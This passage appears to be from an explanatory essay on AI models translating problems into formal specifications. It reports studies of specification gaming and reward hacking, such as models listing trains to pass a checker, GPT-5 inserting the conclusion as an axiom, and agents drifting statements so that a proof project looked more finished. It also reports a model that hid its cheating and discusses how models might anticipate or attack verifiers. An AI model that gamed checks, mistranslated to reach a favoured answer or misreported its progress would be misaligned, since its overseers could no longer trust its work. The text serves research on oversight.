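Several weak checks add up to a strong one if they miss different errors. Three checks that each miss 30% of errors will together miss only 2.7% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they all miss the same errors.

An earlier section used u for the chance that a model misunderstands a problem and e for the chance that, having understood it, the model writes the specification wrongly. With u at 10% and e at 5%, a single translation is wrong 14.5% of the time. If the model translates each problem twice and the system keeps only translations that agree, this removes every writing error, provided the two attempts never make the same one. But a misunderstanding affects every attempt, so 10% of the remaining translations are still wrong, whether the model makes two attempts or ten.

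Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that both kinds of error are common. They ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on all 581 problems. It failed all three times on 142 (24%), and its results varied on another 237 (41%). Comparing attempts could help a lot on the problems where results varied, but perhaps very little on those where the model failed every time.

Using different models doesn't fully solve this. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 129 problems. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both failed on 95 of those, compared with the roughly 27 expected if the three models had failed independently. Some of the overlap is due to hard problems, and the models may have made different errors, which a comparison would reveal. Even so, agreement between models is much weaker evidence than it would be if their failures were independent.

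A model judge has the same weakness, especially when it judges its own work. GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 527 of its own specifications, 191 of which had failed at least one test in the full set. Although it had the problem text and some sample tests as well as the specification, it approved 49 of those 191, or 26%. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed. Even so, the review cut the share of wrong specifications from 36% to 14% of those it approved.

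Showing the translator a program creates another way for the specification and the code to share a mistake. Wang and colleagues found that, for correct programs, 22.7% of model-written specifications passed verification when the model saw only the code, against 18.5% when it also saw the requirement. A specification copied from the code would pass just as easily if the code were wrong, so the higher pass rate doesn't show that the specifications were better.

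Repeated revision can have the same effect. When the researchers let the models use the verifier's feedback to revise specifications for faulty programs, results improved overall, but GPT-5.5 did best after the first revision and then got worse. A faulty program should fail verification, so a model that keeps trying to fix the failure may end up describing the fault as intended behaviour.

A check's independence has to come from the information it uses. The contest tests came from people trying to break real programs, the tutoring system's back-translator worked without the student's proof, and Ma and colleagues' attacking auditors worked without the official fix. Independent checks don't make up for gaps in the original text, and a model that deliberately looks for errors they will miss may still get past them.

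### Compared with informal reasoning

These error rates matter more because translation is not clearly more accurate than free-form reasoning. In the experiments described earlier, GPT-4 did about as well with either method on logic problems, and models often did better on constraint problems by solving them directly.

Agarwal and colleagues took 187 of the contest problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and asked it for a Python program instead. It solved 153 of them, so it could usually solve a problem that it had failed to state correctly in Verus. In terms of the earlier formula, e was the larger problem. The sample includes only failed specifications, so it doesn't show which approach is better overall.

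Ma and colleagues found that formal verification helped considerably on the same 500 bug reports, but only when the specification was correct. Without formal tools, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote repairs that passed the project's tests 85.0% of the time. When it first wrote its own specification and verified its work against it, the pass rate was 83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the formal language. When the researchers gave it a correct specification, the rate rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%. On a second collection with much larger repairs, writing its own specification lowered the model's success rate from 61.2% to about 50%.

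Careful informal checking can also compete with formal proof. HoarePrompt goes through a program statement by statement, describes in ordinary language what must be true at each point, and then asks a model whether the program meets its requirement. Wang and colleagues found it better than their formal pipeline at judging whether programs are correct. One reason is that the pipeline rejected more than four in five correct programs, because it treats a specification that fails to parse or a proof that times out as evidence of a faulty program.

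That makes the pipeline a poor judge of which programs are faulty, but a supervisor might still value it if a successful proof were trustworthy. The results allow an estimate. Across the three models, 18.5% of correct programs passed verification, and so did 6.8% of faulty ones. If half of all programs are faulty, a program that passes is correct with probability

18.5 ÷ (18.5 + 6.8) ≈ 73%.

The figure for GPT-5.5 alone is 87%. A proof against a specification that a model has just written is therefore useful evidence, but it falls well short of the near-certainty that "proof" suggests.

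A proof against a correct specification is much stronger. When Claude Opus 4.8 worked from one, an average of 95.1% of its repairs passed the project's tests, and 94.2% also passed verification. When Ma and colleagues instead gave it requirements in carefully structured English, 97.8% passed the tests, but auditors found faults that brought the figure down to 80.0%. The comparison somewhat favors formal specifications, because only the agents that had them could run a verifier while they worked. But a verifier needs a formal specification, so being able to run one is part of the benefit of translation.

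## When the translator has a reason to mistranslate

Most of the error rates in the previous section come from models that had no incentive to mistranslate. Someone who uses formal methods to contain an AI they don't trust can't assume that it has no such incentive. A wrong line that favours one answer can get into a specification by chance, by selection or on purpose, and in the lab example all three can produce the same line.

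A model that misreads "only if" writes the lab rule backwards by chance, as Trained(x) → MayEnter(x).

A system that retries can select for mistranslations. Suppose it asks for a new translation whenever the solver returns "unknown". The faithful rule always gives "unknown", so the system discards it every time and keeps the first reversed rule the model produces. If the model reverses the rule in 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one reversal in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

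To mistranslate deliberately, the model has to work out that a faithful translation of the rule won't get Bo into the lab, and reverse the rule for that reason.

A reviewer who sees only the finished line can't tell which of these happened, though a large number of translations may show a pattern. Chance errors push answers in all directions, and many leave the solver without an answer, as when the model left out that Harry is a person. Errors caused by selection lean toward the kinds of translation the system keeps. Deliberate errors lean toward answers that benefit the model, and they may appear mainly where nobody checks.

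### Selection without intent

Suppose a model translates 1,000 mathematical statements into Lean and mistranslates 5% of them. An automatic prover proves 90% of the mistranslated statements, because many of them are trivial, but only 30% of the faithful ones, which are hard. It proves 45 of the 50 mistranslated statements and 285 of the 950 faithful ones, so about 14% of the 330 proved statements are mistranslations. That is nearly three times the original error rate, even though no part of the system was designed to produce wrong results.

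In general, if a share q of the translations is unfaithful, and the prover proves a share a of the unfaithful statements and b of the faithful ones, then the unfaithful share of the proved results is

qa ÷ (qa + (1 − q)b).

These numbers are invented, but the formula shows what matters. The table keeps q at 5% and a at 90%.

| Faithful statements the prover can prove (b) | Proved results that are unfaithful |
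|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 0% | 100% |

Selection gets worse as problems get harder. A stronger prover reduces it for true statements but not for false ones, because no prover can prove a faithful translation of a false claim. Any proof found for one must therefore be a proof of a different statement.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with two bad translations of the extreme value theorem. One leaves out the requirement that there be at least one input, which makes the statement false, so no prover will prove it. The other is the trivial version from the previous section, with "for every" and "there is" swapped. A prover will accept this one, and the paper describes this kind of failure as the most likely in practice "precisely because it remains provable".

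*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a way to catch some of these mistranslations. If a contest problem has exactly one answer, but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to the formal version, the formal version must be wrong. For example, a translator might turn "the smallest prime above 10" into "a prime above 10", so that both 11 and 13 can be proved correct.

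This test flagged 1.8% of 626 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. The true share is at least that high, because the test only catches translations loose enough to allow a second answer. When smaller open models translated the problems, the unfaithful share of accepted statements was highest for the AIME, a difficult American contest, lower for the easier AMC, and lowest for a general collection called MATH-500. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would the fact that harder problems are harder to translate.

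Models also tend to correct the mathematics they translate, even without a prover to select for correct mathematics. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) changed a number or symbol in written proofs and asked models to translate the altered versions. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept the change only 6.3% of the time on average, and otherwise nearly always restored the original. They kept changes to the theorem's statement more often.

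### Training on whatever passes

Selection can also happen during training, where it changes the model itself. Developers train many reasoning models by having them attempt problems, checking the attempts with a program, and making the kinds that pass more likely in future. If unfaithful specifications pass, the model learns to write more of them.

Training can reward a model for writing a trivial specification. *TLA-Prover* (2026) trains a model to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how computer systems behave over time, and notes that every prompt has a solution whose main condition is always true. A model rewarded only for passing would learn to write that solution. *SpecRL* (2026) gives empty specifications a score of zero, because one that passes could otherwise score higher than a meaningful one that fails.

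*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a puzzle about trains. A model reads descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train with a red car goes east". A program then checks whether the rule gives every train the right direction.

GPT-5 and other models trained with such checks sometimes just listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes the check but explains nothing. Models trained without this kind of reward, including GPT-4.5, never did this. GPT-5-mini did it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, 40 such answers came on the ten easier levels of the puzzle and 458 on the ten harder ones.

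To test whether training was the cause, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each with a different checker. One checker used the original trains. The other renamed the trains first, so a list of the old names failed but a real rule still worked. The copy trained with the first checker increasingly learned to pass without finding a rule, while the other copy hardly did.

This is one benchmark, and its task is to write a rule instead of a translation. But a developer might well train a translator with the same kind of reward, given for any formal text the checker accepts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models exploit badly written instructions more often, in tasks ranging from programming to customer service. A model trained this way could have a lasting tendency to write specifications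 that pass the checker, whether or not it has anything like intentions.

### Asking for a proof of a chosen answer

The most direct test of whether models distort their translations is *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, April 2026), which gave 303 logic problems in ordinary English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to turn the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem. Each problem needed its own vocabulary, so no library constrained the translations.

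In most of the experiment, the models wrote the translation and the proof in one pass, under three sets of instructions:

- Free choice: prove the conclusion true, prove it false, or answer "uncertain".
- Named answer: prove the answer given in the prompt, or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once with "true" and once with "false".
- Named answer with a hint: the same, but with a note that a literal translation might not be enough, and no example of reporting failure.

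In the second design, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, leaving a gap for the proof. It then received this translation and the original text, and had to fill in the proof without changing anything else.

The researchers ran everything three times. The table gives their results on the 203 problems from FOLIO, a collection written by experts. "Declined" means the model answered "uncertain" or reported failure.

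| Instructions | GPT-5 declined | GPT-5's other answers that were right | DeepSeek-R1 declined | DeepSeek-R1's other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 43.1% | 93.8% | 42.9% | 93.9% |
| Prove "true" | 65.7% | 88.9% | 64.4% | 87.9% |
| Prove "false" | 72.2% | 89.9% | 71.8% | 91.8% |
| Prove "true", with hint | 61.7% | 86.2% | 61.6% | 87.9% |
| Prove "false", with hint | 67.9% | 86.0% | 67.7% | 91.2% |
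| Two stages | 26.9% | 70.5% | 36.7% | 78.2% |

The correct answer is something other than "true" for 64.5% of the problems and something other than "false" for 69.5%. A model that never distorted a translation should therefore decline to prove "true" and "false" at those rates. Both models came close to these rates, so they mostly reported failure when the named answer was wrong.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in one pass. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to examine 124 wrong answers from these runs, and it classified the translation as faithful in 95. The hint may have had some effect, since 17 of 49 wrong answers came from unfaithful translations with it, compared with 12 of 75 without it, but these numbers are small.

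The researchers also looked for problems that a model had proved both true and false, which faithful translations of consistent premises shouldn't allow. On FOLIO, they found between 7 and 11 such problems for each model and set of instructions. Most occurred because the premises FOLIO supplied contradicted each other. After they removed the faulty problems, between 0 and 4 remained.

### What changed with two stages

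Both models got more answers wrong with the two-stage design, even though it should make cheating harder because the model has already committed to a translation. On FOLIO, 90 of GPT-5's 111 wrong answers were "true" or "false" when the problem's text doesn't settle the question, as in the one about Bo.

In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage, against the prompt's instructions. A simple program found these runs by comparing the two versions. The researchers set aside two runs with faulty problems and classified the other 105. In 59 of them, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Another 17 added common knowledge that the premises didn't contain, 13 added something invented, and 12 created a contradiction, from which Lean can prove anything.

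GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly when it was stuck. On problems where it added them in some runs and not in others, the runs with additions took an average of 2.06 attempts, against 1.31 for the rest. The second-stage prompt probably contributed. It asked for complete code with a valid proof, showed only a successful example, and gave the model no way to correct its translation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have caused some of the unfaithfulness.

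Instructions can give the translator a better option than mistranslating. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a model writes formal rules for a game and tries to prove whether a level can be won. The prompt tells the model to label any unestablished premise as an open assumption and, if the proof fails, to report where.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation in the second stage. Its mistakes were already in the first-stage translation, so comparing the stages can't reveal them. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the model mistranslated, so their evidence doesn't show which model was less faithful overall.

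### The Olympic medals

In one FOLIO problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic Games. To derive the conclusion, the solver needs a linking rule: if an event took place somewhere and a country won the most medals there, then that country won the most medals at that event.

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
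|---|---|---|
| Premise in Lean | The US won the most medals in a place, Tokyo | The US won the most medals at an event, the last Olympics |
| Conclusion in Lean | The US won the most medals at an event, the last Olympics | The same as its premise |
| Second stage | Added the conclusion as an axiom | Changed nothing, since the proof was trivial |
| Final answer | Uncertain | True |

GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully but left out the linking rule. The conclusion could not be proved without that rule, so GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain" because it recognized that the axiom was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning trace that taking the premise to be about the event "would make the theorem trivial", but it used that reading anyway, and the model judge did not catch this.

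The correct answer is "true", so a supervisor who scored only the answers would have preferred the unfaithful translation. Most people would also read the sentence as DeepSeek-R1 did. But Tokyo also hosted the summer Games in 1964, and if the premise had been about those Games, the same translation would have produced a valid proof of an unsupported claim.

In a second case, which is harder to excuse, DeepSeek-R1 translated a conclusion about "a design by Max" into Lean code about a design that Max adores. It described this reinterpretation in its trace and concluded that the answer was uncertain, but then answered "true". The correct answer was "false". The judge missed this too.

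These cases don't show that the translator mistranslated on purpose, and Kim and colleagues don't claim that they do. They count a translation as gaming if its errors allow a proof that a faithful translation would not. Selection can produce such errors as easily as deliberate choice can. Their checks focus on wrong answers, problems proved both ways and changes between stages, so an unfaithful translation that gives the right answer will usually go undetected. When they checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found 6 errors it had missed and some false alarms.

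The pressure was also mild, because the prompts named an answer but gave the model no stake in reaching it. So the experiment shows that two models from 2025 mostly didn't distort their translations when asked for a particular result, but not what a model would do if it had a strong reason to get that result.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026, and there is reason to doubt that the reassuring part of the result would hold for them. The independent evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs in the tests, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. The British government's AI Security Institute found that models didn't consistently admit to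 attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Neither study tested translation, but a supervisor can't assume that a newer model will report failure as readily as GPT-5 did.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of recent agents translating under pressure. It describes AI agents formalizing part of a major result in quantum computing. The agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. When a proof was difficult, they sometimes changed the statement so that it no longer made the intended claim, which the paper calls statement drift.

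Lean accepted two mistranslations. In one case, the paper states that a sum equals a matrix expression, but an early Lean draft defined the sum as that expression, so the equation was true by definition. In the other, a theorem that was supposed to construct an object assumed that the object already existed.

Drift also made the project look more finished than it was. On 29 April, the code contained only one marked gap, but 114 of the 283 statements it was meant to establish were not yet fully formalized. When the agents restored the intended statements, the number of marked gaps rose from one to ten, so a supervisor who rewarded agents for closing gaps would have been rewarding drift.

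Lu and colleagues responded with automatic scanners, including one that flags theorems whose assumptions repeat their conclusion. They later ran another scanner, which looks for unproved intermediate assumptions, on old versions of the code. It flagged 63 declarations in the 6 May version and none from 11 May onward, when they began running it on every change. One of the mathematicians behind the original proof also checked the final statements. An agent trying to get difficult code to compile could produce everything in this record without deliberate deception. But the scanners and reviewers caught the drift without needing any information about its cause.

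### What favours the formal step

A specification is a fixed object. A supervisor can store it before anyone sees the answer and have a program reject any proof that comes with different axioms. This check would have stopped all of GPT-5's additions. In prose, a model can change what it means by a word halfway through an argument, and no program will reliably detect the change.

A supervisor can also limit what the translator knows. If a model formalizes the lab's rules before anyone asks about Bo, it can't adjust them to fit his case. DeepSeek-R1 could not have matched the Olympic premise to the conclusion if it had never seen the conclusion. But separately translated texts may not fit together, and the solver would then return "unknown" more often.

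Another check is to compare the translation with a second one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software written by AI agents, proposes having independent agents work from the same standard, an old technique that used to cost too much. If an honest second translator reverses the lab rule 5% of the time, comparing the two versions will expose a deliberate reversal 95% of the time. The real figure could be lower because models often make the same misreadings, as the overlap between their failures showed.

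Another check is to translate the specification back into English and compare the result with the original problem. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes this check on Lean proofs of nine open conjectures. The translating model was instructed to preserve any deviation from the original instead of repairing it.

This can miss faults that appear only when lines are read together. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a model judge approved the back-translation of a theorem whose assumptions contradicted each other. The researchers therefore added a program that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion. The same check should catch contradictory axioms like the ones GPT-5 added in 12 cases.

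The most ambitious argument for the formal step concerns what a verified program can hide. Chlipala's *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* starts from the worry that nobody can list every way an attacker might take over a system. He argues that a specification doesn't have to:

1. Take any specification that forbids at least one behaviour that a program could produce.
2. Suppose an attacker could make the system run code of the attacker's choice. The attacker could then make it produce the forbidden behaviour.
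3. The proof covers every possible run and shows that the forbidden behaviour never occurs.
4. So the attacker can't make the system run arbitrary code, even though the specification never mentions attacks.

His example is an online service that adds positive numbers. Suppose its specification requires only that every result be positive. Even this requirement rules out a takeover, because an attacker with full control could make the service return zero.

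That specification isn't enough to make the service trustworthy, however. It would allow the service to answer 7 when asked for 2 + 2, or to give wrong sums to one particular customer. A full functional specification requires the correct sum for every request, which leaves no freedom in the results. How much a program can hide therefore depends on how much its specification leaves open. In the seating puzzle from an earlier section, two arrangements satisfy the rules, so a verified program could always choose the one that suits Bob.

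Chlipala concedes that people will probably give a superintelligent AI too much latitude for a short specification to cover. He also accepts that a specification can overlook something, such as secrets that leak through a program's response time. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes a similar concession about side channels like timing, and recommends formal verification as one of several layers of defence.

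Chlipala's argument applies when people already trust the specification and someone attacks the program. A translate-then-execute system has a more basic difficulty. The untrusted model writes the specification, so the argument shows only that the program will do what the model wrote.

### What the translator still controls

A model that writes a specification also chooses its names and definitions. A solver treats names as arbitrary labels and would give the same result if every "Trained" became "P7", but human readers take much of the meaning from the names. A rule that reads well can therefore be wrong because of a definition further down. The design that Max "adores" shows that a model judge can also miss a wrong word in the text it is judging.

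The proof then lends the specification authority. Readers already lean towards approving specifications, and a message that Lean has accepted the result gives them another reason to stop checking. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* criticizes much of the enthusiasm for AI-written proofs because it rests on the assumption that formal work must be careful. Its authors know this is false from having written plenty of bad formal code themselves.

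A capable model may also anticipate the checks. Accidental errors don't adapt to a new test, so a test that catches 80% of them this year will probably catch about 80% next year. A model with something to gain may behave differently once it can predict the test, so the catch rate for accidental errors is weak evidence of how many deliberate ones the test will catch. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* adds that a very capable AI might attack the verifier itself, and lists building verifiers that can withstand such attacks as an open problem in the field.

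These are serious objections to trusting a specification just because it is formal. Whether they are also objections to translating at all depends on how the same model would behave in prose, where it also chooses the words and can anticipate its readers.

### Would prose be easier to bend?

A deliberate distortion is probably harder to catch in prose than in a formal translation, at least for long arguments. The earlier step-count model compared forty free-form steps with six translated statements. Suppose an AI distorts one item in either set, and a reviewer has time to read six items and notices the distortion half the time when reading the item that contains it. With six statements, the reviewer catches it 50% of the time. With forty steps, a random six include the distorted one only 15% of the time, so the reviewer catches it 7.5% of the time.

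The specification keeps its advantage unless its names and proof make reviewers so trusting that they catch a deliberately mistranslated statement less than 7.5% of the time. The advantage disappears for a short argument, where the reviewer can read every step. Prose may even be safer then, because forcing a conclusion in prose often leaves a bad inference that a careful reader can spot, while a solver's derivation never contains one.

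Experiments also support this, though weakly. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which prompts biased towards a wrong answer cut accuracy by a third, while the models' free-form reasoning justified that answer without mentioning the prompt. When Kim and colleagues told their models which answer to prove, the share of correct verdicts fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points on FOLIO. But the earlier work used different models and problems, and Kim and colleagues let their models report failure. A fair test would give one model the same problems, named answers and permission to report failure in both prose and Lean, but no such test appears to exist.

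A supervisor can also keep the model's prose reasoning alongside the translation. In both of DeepSeek-R1's cases, the problem was stated in the reasoning trace but hidden in the specification, so a supervisor who compared the two would have caught both mistranslations. A trace with no sign of a problem is still weak evidence that the translation is faithful, because the experiments with planted hints showed that models don't always write down what influenced them. GPT-5 doesn't show its full trace, so nobody outside OpenAI could have compared it with the specification.
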